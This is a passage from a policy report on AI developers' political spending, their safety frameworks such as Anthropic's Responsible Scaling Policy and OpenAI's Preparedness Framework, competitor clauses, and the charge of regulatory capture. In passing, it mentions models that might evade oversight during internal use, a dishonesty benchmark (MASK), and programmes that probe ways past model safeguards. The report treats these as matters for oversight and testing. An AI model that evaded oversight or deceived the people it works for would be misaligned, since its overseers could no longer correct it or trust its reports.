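| Raised by its super PACs, from filings | $80.8 million | About $29.7 million |
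| Spent for or against candidates | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The first network's filing figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, and the total it claims comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The total claimed by Public First's non-profit comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The other two Public First figures are this report's sums from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, excluding transfers between Public First's super PACs. The networks' own totals are higher than those in the filings partly because they include the non-profits.

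AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First spent money in support of regulation, though less than its opponents, so one industry critic's statement to Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is no longer true.

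The clearest clash was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, a law that binds frontier developers, so opposing him was about as close as election spending comes to taking a position on a rule. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

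Spending on most other races reveals less. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money spent on a candidate who is almost certain to win buys goodwill with a future lawmaker, but doesn't show which clause the donor wants that lawmaker to support.

### Gifts by companies and gifts by people

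Trackers disagree about whether the largest sums came from companies or individuals. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $50 million given to Leading the Future as corporate money. Transformer lists the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz as individual donations and adds that such gifts "may not reflect the views or preferences of the company itself". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines donations from companies and individuals in a total of more than $180 million.

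The distinction between company and employee donations matters because employees don't always give to the side their employer favours. Transformer's tracker lists $250,000 from a Google DeepMind employee to Public First's main super PAC and $100,000 from a Meta employee to the two partner committees. Grouping these donations by employer would make it look as if Google and Meta were funding the campaign for stricter AI regulation.

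Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reported that Meta was funding super PACs to shape AI policy in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were both backing another for California's legislative races. The newsletter article *Paying for Power* puts Meta's funds at more than $65 million across at least four super PACs. Unlike the Brockmans' gifts, this spending is clearly the company's own choice. Little of it would appear in a study of Congress, because it largely concerns state elections, and states can reject new rules without a federal law.

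### OpenAI and Leading the Future

OpenAI's stated policy now conflicts with its president's donations. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had supported the RAISE Act. Three months earlier, Leading the Future, a group OpenAI's president has donated to, was spending millions to keep one of that law's authors out of Congress.

The disclosed donor lists include Greg and Anna Brockman but not OpenAI. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, relays Transformer's report that OpenAI's Chris Lehane helped create the network. OpenAI responded that Lehane was not involved in the super PAC's legal strategy, which does not address whether he helped set up the network or choose its aims. In October 2026, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

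Timing explains some of the gap. On 12 September 2025, the Brockmans made the gifts that Citation Needed lists, a month after OpenAI had asked California for relief from SB 53. The company and the network wanted much the same thing then. OpenAI later moved towards accepting duties, but the network that received the money did not. They still agree that federal law should override the states' frontier rules.

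A legislator who supported the duties OpenAI now endorses could still have faced a campaign paid for by OpenAI's president, and might reasonably have given more weight to the campaign than to the endorsements. This doesn't prove that the endorsements were insincere, because a president can disagree with company policy, and a gift made in 2025 doesn't show that a position adopted in 2026 is false.

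### Anthropic and Public First

Anthropic's spending matches its public support for mandatory duties for frontier developers. It is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, the network's non-profit. Anthropic gave the money on the condition that it not be used to influence federal elections, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. So by Anthropic's account, it was paying for public education and policy work.

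The condition has limited effect. By the end of September 2026, Public First Action had passed about $24 million to the network's three super PACs. It says it has raised more than $80 million, so it could have made these transfers without using Anthropic's gift. But Anthropic's money for policy work frees other donors' money for elections. The condition also didn't cover Anthropic's staff, and Amodei gave his $1 million directly to a super PAC.

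Citation Needed's *Public First* notes a different objection, that Anthropic is pushing policies that would benefit its own business. The spending can't settle this, because a company would give to the same group whether it sincerely wanted to be regulated or expected regulation to hurt its rivals more. "Safeguards" is also too broad to code. It could mean a duty to publish a framework, which Anthropic already has, or a power to block Anthropic's next model. The company's leaked draft bill is better evidence of how much constraint it would accept.

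### Using the money as a check

Anthropic's $20 million gift was more than five times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. The Brockmans' $25 million was about eleven times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the same period. A study that relied on LD-2 lobbying forms would miss most of the money connected to these two companies and the clearest evidence of whether it supports or opposes AI regulation.

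Even complete spending figures would not be enough to calculate how often developers propose rules that would bind themselves, because the amount a company gives doesn't show whether a rule would add to its own burden. Spending can show how much a company is willing to pay to support a position it has already stated. Anthropic's gift makes its general support for regulation more credible, since opposing regulation or staying silent would have cost less.

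The lobbying reports for the last quarter of 2026, due in January 2027, will offer a similar small test. They cover the months when members of Congress put forward the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. If OpenAI or Anthropic reports no lobbying on any of the three, its general promises to support federal legislation will have required little of it. If a company names all three, readers will still need its letters to find out whether it asked Congress to keep or remove the power to block dangerous models.

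## What the companies' own safety frameworks commit them to

A safety framework should be the most self-binding document a frontier developer publishes, because its rules apply only to the company that wrote it. Almost every promise in a framework counts as self-binding, so the self-binding rate can't distinguish a strict framework from a loose one. The wording matters more, because a promise to stop training a model until its safeguards work restricts a company much more than a promise to publish a report about the model. Anthropic made the stricter promise in 2023, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay a dangerous model only in situations that depend on what its competitors do.

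### The pause commitment of 2023

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a framework of this kind. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. If a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop training or deploying it.

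Anthropic's commitment is coded here as a voluntary proposal that bound only Anthropic and could have added a very large burden. It applied whether or not other developers made the same promise. But Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

It revised the details several times before it gave up the main promise:

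- **October 2024:** It doubled the time allowed between full rounds of testing, from three months to six. It also replaced tests chosen in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from the danger level.
- **March 2025:** It dropped a promise to define the tests for the next danger level before building models that reached the current one.
- **May 2025:** It decided that its next security standard, ASL-3, did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

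Anthropic gave a reason for each change. In May 2025, for example, it argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round a model's protections, and that few employees could steal the model. That is plausible, and some other revisions made the policy stricter, such as by adding new danger levels. But Anthropic both set the standard and had to meet it, and in May 2025 it narrowed the standard just before it had to comply.

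### What version 3 promises

Anthropic replaced its whole Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on 2 December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Its central table lists dangerous capabilities, what Anthropic plans to do about each, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

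The table below is this report's own coding of the main clauses in version 3.4.

| Subject | Operative words | How firmly Anthropic is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against help with known chemical and biological weapons | "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections" | Firm, though the specific measures may change |
| Goals for better safeguards | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" | Stated aim |
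| Reports on the risks of its models | "We will publish Risk Reports", every three to six months | Firm |
| Using the safeguards a report describes | Keep to the description "or track and report" changes | Must comply or explain |
| Outside review of risk reports in general | "We will work toward a practice" | Stated aim |
| Outside review of a heavily redacted report on a highly capable model | "we will complete a full external review process" | Firm, if both conditions hold |
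| Yearly outside check on whether Anthropic followed its own procedures | "we will commission a third-party review" | Firm |
| Delaying a model | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Depends on competitors |
| Industry recommendations | "cannot commit" | Not bound |

Most of the firm promises are about publishing and procedure. The main exception is Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filtering out dangerous requests and paying outsiders who find ways past the filters. That promise limits what Anthropic can sell, but it only preserves protections the company already had.

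The reporting duties still have some value, because an honest report would give legislators and employees something to act on. Anthropic promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is good enough and whether a model goes ahead.

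Two further requirements apply when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, must both approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

Since February, Anthropic has tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. In April, it let the trust request an outside review of a risk report and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers. In July, it stopped guaranteeing all staff with regular clearance access to completely unredacted reports and instead guaranteed it to at least 200 employees, because some information had become too sensitive to share widely. It also committed to disclosing when it redacts a public report.

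### Security against theft of model weights

The gap between the two columns is clearest in the row about AI that can automate research. Someone who stole the weights of such a model could run it without the developer's safeguards and use it to develop weapons or build even better AI.

| | Anthropic's plan for itself | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Operative words | "Resource and complete significant 'moonshot R&D for security' projects" | "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
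| What would count as success | Anthropic funds and finishes the projects | Stolen weights would not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if top-tier states backed the thieves |
| Target | Author alone | Author and peers |
| Binding strength | Voluntary | Voluntary, with no promise to comply alone |
| Added burden | Unclear | Probably large |

SL4 is the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It is meant to stop most ordinary operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations.

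Anthropic promises to work on securing its model weights, but not to achieve the result the recommendation describes. It could keep its promise by finishing every research project, even if none of the ideas worked and the weights were no safer than before. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, which should make insider theft harder. But it doesn't say how secure the weights must be before it trains a more capable model.

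It is unclear how much the plan added to Anthropic's burden, because the company was already doing much of the work. According to its update log, Anthropic had launched the planned projects by 2 April 2026, and then replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. The 2023 policy, by contrast, made adequate security a condition of continuing to train and deploy models.

### The competitor clauses

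Anthropic kept a conditional form of the pause in an appendix on competitors. Two of its three clauses apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will "imminently" have a highly capable model, and "clear evidence" shows that no competitor soon will | To have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it does or loses its lead |
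| Competitors are careful | "Strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | "Strong evidence" that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | "A significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

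Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are each a few months from a highly capable model. One competitor has excellent safeguards, and the other publishes almost nothing about its own. Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, so the clause about its lead doesn't apply. It also can't show that every competitor is careful, so it doesn't have to delay to match the better one. At most, it would have to try to copy a particular safeguard that was practical for it to adopt.

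Anthropic's clauses require a delay only when the company would lose relatively little by stopping, either because nobody is close behind or because everyone else is also being careful. They don't require one in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably when a pause would matter most. The clauses also depend on information that competitors usually keep secret. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not know enough to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgement.

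In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence making explicit that it can still pause in other situations. It now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even where no clause requires it, a commitment that is hard to break because it only requires Anthropic to consider pausing.

### Whether one company can stop alone

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It wrote that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough that it wanted to prepare.

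The argument depends on two assumptions: that competitors would not slow down if Anthropic did, and that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. Both could be true, but OpenAI could make the same argument about Anthropic, and each could then continue because the other had not stopped. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic can influence other companies more when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

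The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic that month for racing towards AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's prospectus as making AI-driven improvement of its own AI the core of its business plan. A company with that plan can't attribute the race entirely to its competitors.

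The collective action argument is strongest for a complete halt to development, because a company that halts alone may soon have no influence. It is weaker for protecting model weights. If Anthropic reached SL4 by itself, a hostile state would find it harder to steal one of the world's best models, whatever OpenAI did. Strong security costs money and slows researchers down, so Anthropic might lose some of its lead. Those drawbacks matter, but they don't show that acting alone would be useless.

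*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was more favourable. GovAI thought it better "to be honest about constraints" than to keep commitments a company won't follow. It valued the new risk reports and public goals, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. It also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

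GovAI is right that a false promise could mislead legislators into thinking the problem was solved. But if Anthropic had trained a dangerous model without adequate safeguards under the old promise, anyone could have pointed to the commitment it had broken. Under version 3, Anthropic could do the same thing, publish a candid report about the risk, and still comply.

### OpenAI's framework and the others

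OpenAI's competitor clause lets it relax its duties when a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic's clauses make its duties stricter when competitors are careful or far behind. In practice the two approaches can have the same result, because neither company promises to hold back a model while a careless competitor goes ahead.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Until then, according to Fortune (2025), the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The revised version allows the release of "high risk" models with suitable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) adds that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune reported that such adjustments could extend even to models OpenAI judged a "critical risk".

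OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and say publicly that it was making an adjustment. The Decoder reported another condition, that overall risk must not increase. As written, this last condition is a real limit, but OpenAI would decide whether it had been met, and a company can nearly always argue that releasing another dangerous model adds little risk when a similar one is already available.

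The table compares Anthropic's version 3.4 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Firm duty or stated aim | Firm on reports and existing protections; the strictest safeguards are recommendations | Firm on safeguards before releasing a "High" model; must "halt further development" of a "Critical" one until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Competitor clause | Must delay only if it is clearly ahead or all close competitors are careful | May relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
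| Who may change the text | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust | OpenAI |
| Outside review | A yearly check on procedure; a full review of risk reports only under certain conditions | Outside tests when OpenAI thinks a release calls for them and they are feasible |

On paper, OpenAI now has the firmer rule about stopping. That rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI also took practical action at the time by introducing new monitoring that used about 20%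 more computing power.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level and said it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI defines this level as being able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A company that can rewrite a rule as a model nears the threshold is bound by little more than its reputation, though it is reasonable to improve a framework after a serious incident, and the revision may make it stricter.

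Anthropic's board must approve any change to its safety policy, but the trust has only an advisory role. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely control Anthropic through a special share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The people who would want to loosen the policy in a close race may therefore have the power to do it.

The other developers' frameworks from 2025 also vary in how much they depend on competitors. Google DeepMind wrote that it might not adopt its protocols unless other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta promised to stop developing a model at its highest risk level, which covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A dangerous ability that a competitor's model already offered might therefore not count.

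Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, though it also considered how much a model added to what people could already do with existing tools. xAI set numerical targets, which are easy to check. One was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK, which a model that lied 45% of the time would have met.

### When Anthropic reached its own threshold

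In November 2026 Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, the most demanding in its policy. This was the first real test of version 3 of the policy.

A company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. The trend must also seem likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example, if effective computing power increases ninefold in a normal year, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold increase.

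In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach.

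Anthropic's statements then changed quickly. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|
| August | AI progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
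| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Acting on expectations also makes sense, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it has already happened.

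METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had examined the August figures with access to an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's report, just short of the required doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July, so this isn't evidence that Anthropic hid a clear result.

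METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November decision on expectations of this kind, so the public can't check that decision.

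Reaching the threshold did not trigger an automatic pause. According to the policy, Anthropic should carry out its security research, monitor all critical AI development, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish reports with outside review. It had already finished one of the planned measures, an automated system for finding ways past its protections against biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the system was completed on 6 October, almost three months early.

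It is also unclear whether the competitor clauses applied. They concern a highly capable model that Anthropic has built or will imminently build, but Anthropic said its newest model had not crossed the threshold and didn't say when a future one would. Even if such a model were imminent, the clause about Anthropic's lead would require clear evidence that no competitor was close. OpenAI is racing towards the same goal, so Anthropic would struggle to produce that evidence.

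Twenty days later, Anthropic did more than its policy required. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety work could keep up. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model. These steps were in addition to the delay to its next model and the 14-day wait before using new models to improve their successors.

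Amodei said the delay to training had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety and security were not good enough by January. He called the measures voluntary and unilateral, and hoped to formalise them over time. Two days after his essay, the July text was still the current policy, so the policy did not yet include the new measures.

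Anthropic's pause in releases is the best evidence against reading version 3 as a plan to keep going regardless. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own to slow down except admit outside evaluators. A month later, just after listing on the stock market, it did slow down, at some cost. But Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough, and it can end the pause whenever it likes.

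The waiting period is also short, which limits the sacrifice. Häggström suggested, as an optimistic assumption, that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Anthropic has said it may lengthen the wait.

### How a law can make a framework enforceable

A developer that breaks a promise in a voluntary framework faces few direct consequences. Under California's SB 53, however, a large developer can be fined for breaking the framework it publishes, so a commitment such as "we will test every model before release" works much like a legal requirement.

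A careful lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise less. A company that promises to complete its tests every three months and once finishes three days late could face a penalty, while one that promises tests "at appropriate intervals" would not. Anthropic missed a three-month testing deadline by three days in 2024, before the law existed, and responded by extending the interval to six months.

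The law limits this incentive a little by listing topics that a framework must address. But a framework that covers them all in vague terms may still be legal.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cover legal compliance in separate documents from their wider safety commitments, which lets them avoid choosing between ambition and legal safety. Anthropic says in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it addresses SB 53 "in separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

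The division lets a company set itself a difficult goal without risking a fine each time it falls short, while the public still learns what the goal is. But the strongest promises are probably the ones regulators can't directly enforce. OpenAI says its legal framework covers models it has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally, where the risk is that they might evade its oversight. The Hugging Face attack took place during internal testing, so whether the framework applies to a similar incident could depend on what "in some cases" covers.

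The law also limits what companies can say in their voluntary documents. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company claimed to have a safeguard that it knew didn't exist, calling the document voluntary might not protect it, but it would be much harder to punish a company for missing a goal.

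Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but fear of liability probably wasn't the reason. The company already kept its legal commitments in a separate document, and the collective action argument explains the decision more directly. The law's effect on future wording is a greater concern, because companies may put fewer specific promises in the next versions of their legal frameworks if prosecutors begin to fine them for breaking such promises. Illinois' yearly audits could make the problem worse from 2028, because auditors will look for deviations from the frameworks, and companies can avoid deviating by keeping the wording vague.

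Legislators could remove most of this incentive by setting minimum standards, so that a company gains nothing from a weak promise. Anthropic recommends something similar in its own policy, writing that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

### Whether the companies keep their promises

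*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the broadest check so far on companies' voluntary promises. It scores 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments that companies began signing in 2023, using only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study measured disclosure, so these scores don't prove that security was poor, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. But outsiders get little assurance from a promise they can't check. Anthropic also placed the higher standard for protecting weights among its recommendations for the industry.

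Companies get no credit in the study for promising more. A company that documents an easy promise well will outscore one that attempts something difficult and falls slightly short. A company can therefore score high on the White House commitments without accepting much constraint.

Anthropic has also reviewed its own compliance. In October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its first policy:

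- It finished a round of tests three days late.
- It changed the tasks it used to test how well models work on their own, without updating the policy to match.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for. The margin was meant to allow for models trained with six times as much computing power.

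Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. The missing techniques could have mattered most, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability may make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, which few outsiders could have compiled. It then revised the policy so that the late tests and the missing safety margin would not have violated it, because it had concluded that the original requirements were too rigid or beyond what its methods could do.

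Anthropic has a better record on its newer, softer goals. By April 2026 it had met two of them, besides finishing its automated testing system early. It had expressed only "moderate confidence" that it would finish the system on time, so that goal was not trivial. It compared the system with the bug bounties it ran from April to September, in which outsiders looked for ways past the same protections. But Anthropic set the goal, chose the comparison and judged the result itself.

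The yearly third-party check in version 3.4 should provide some outside evidence, but Anthropic limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every risk report on time and sent each to the right people without judging whether the models were safe enough to release.

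## What predicts whether a company proposes to bind itself

A rule that costs a company money can still leave it better off. It may drive customers away from rivals, make a disaster less likely, or stop the government from doing something worse. A company gains from a rule when

s × L + V + W > C.

L is the profit that rivals lose because the rule leaves them with fewer customers, and s is the share of that profit the company gains. V is the value to the company of lower risk, W is the value to it of avoiding worse rules, and C is its own cost, including sales lost to delay. L excludes what rivals pay their auditors, because that money goes to the auditors.

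Suppose a yearly audit costs every developer $20 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $200 million. The smaller company may have to raise its prices or train fewer models, and some of its customers will then move to the larger one.

If ten of these smaller companies each lose $5 million in profit this way and the larger company picks up 30% of the total, it gains $15 million, which is less than the $20 million it pays for its own audit. But if the audit law also makes a licensing law one percentage point less likely, and the licensing law would cost the company $1 billion, the company gains another $10 million in expected value. It then comes out $5 million ahead, before counting any benefit from safer AI.

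If the law exempts small developers, the company no longer gains the $15 million and loses $10 million overall, so it should support the audit only if safer AI is worth at least that much to it. These amounts are invented, and outsiders don't know the real ones. The condition is still useful because each of the seven explanations below emphasizes a different part of it.

### Low added burden

Companies may mostly propose rules that require what they already do. C is then close to zero, and even a small benefit, such as a favourable headline, is enough to motivate a proposal. If this is right, companies should back duties close to their current practice and oppose heavier ones.

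OpenAI's January 2025 blueprint fits this well, since only one of its 15 self-binding proposals would have legally required the company to do something new. CSIS found that two of the nine schemes it compared had the lightest requirements. One was the Seoul commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in 2024, probably after negotiating the text. The other was a transparency framework that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Anthropic's framework was also the only one of the nine without security measures, such as protection for model weights. A preference for light requirements doesn't explain that omission, because Anthropic already had its own security standards and could have proposed them with little extra burden.

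It also doesn't explain why companies facing a similar burden disagreed about California's SB 53. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all published safety frameworks by September 2025, so the bill would have required little new from any of them, yet Anthropic endorsed it and OpenAI lobbied against it. The explanation also fits the 2026 plans less well, because they include duties that would be new for the companies proposing them, such as undergoing government evaluations that OpenAI, which proposed them, could not refuse.

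### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from a cost increase it also has to pay, as long as the increase hurts its rivals more. The rivals sell less or charge more, which lets the firm raise its own prices.

*The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) argues that companies may support costly climate rules when the rules cost their competitors more. A power company that burns gas, for example, pays less under a carbon price than a competitor that burns coal. Researchers can use emissions data to estimate roughly what such a rule would cost each company. They have no equivalent measure for frontier AI, so the same argument is much harder to test there.

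If companies are trying to raise rivals' costs, they should favour rules that burden rivals more than themselves, and several of their proposals do. Anthropic has pressed for tighter chip controls, which would restrict Chinese developers and place little burden on Anthropic. OpenAI wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that hadn't been through a recognised safety evaluation, at a time when it already had a testing agreement with the government. But the clearest examples, such as the chip controls, bind only other parties, so this motive explains them better than it explains the duties that companies propose for themselves.

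OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed the most detailed duties, while Google and Meta have mostly asked for relief. This is evidence against the theory that companies propose costly rules to burden smaller rivals. A fixed cost is easiest to bear for the companies with the most revenue, so if that were the motive, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon should be the keenest on expensive audits.

Compliance costs are also small compared with the cost of entering the market. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) found a strong tendency towards market concentration because models are expensive to train and cheap to run. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which is more than five times the $20 million in the example above.

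### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to it because the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few of them hold most of the resources.

Critics make this charge in two incompatible forms. Some say the leading developers want rules that only they can afford. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, wrote that Amodei's plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He said it could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needs AI to remain an oligopoly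 unless its revenue keeps growing at an extraordinary rate.

Others worry about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies exert influence. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) argue that safety practices such as evaluations and benchmarks can steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The AI Now Institute found that the vast majority of government efforts on AI safety were voluntary and led by industry.

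A company that wanted to drive out start-ups would ask for strict rules with few exemptions, while one that wanted weak oversight would ask for voluntary standards. In its 2025 submissions, OpenAI offered voluntary testing in return for protection from state laws and liability, which looks much more like the second strategy. The 2026 plans are stricter but exempt small developers.

The most detailed objection from a competitor came from Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, published Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for slower progress. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the leading companies a "cartel" that was asking to bend competition rules and set everyone else's standards.

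Gomez's main precedent is credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three rating firms for use in its capital rules, without publishing criteria for how others could join them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. They collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave subprime mortgage securities their highest grade.

OpenAI's plan for outside evaluators could repeat this problem if the government certified a few assessors and never said how others could qualify. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would fail in the opposite way, because it let evaluators certify themselves. The June version of Anthropic's plan suggested pooling evaluators' funding, which addresses Gomez's point about who pays.

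### Whether the thresholds would catch the companies' rivals

The usual reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the proposed rules exempt small developers. The table gives this report's own estimate of which developers two sets of thresholds would cover, based on the Epoch AI count of training runs cited earlier and general knowledge of the companies' size.

| Company | State laws' heavier duties: above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Anthropic's framework: above 10²⁵ operations, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |
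|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, xAI | Covered | Covered |
| Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | Large enough; computing unclear | Probably covered |
| Anthropic | Large enough; computing unclear | Covered, by Anthropic's own intention |
| Cohere | Unclear on both tests | Unclear on both tests |
| Start-ups that build on other companies' models | Exempt in most cases | Exempt in most cases |

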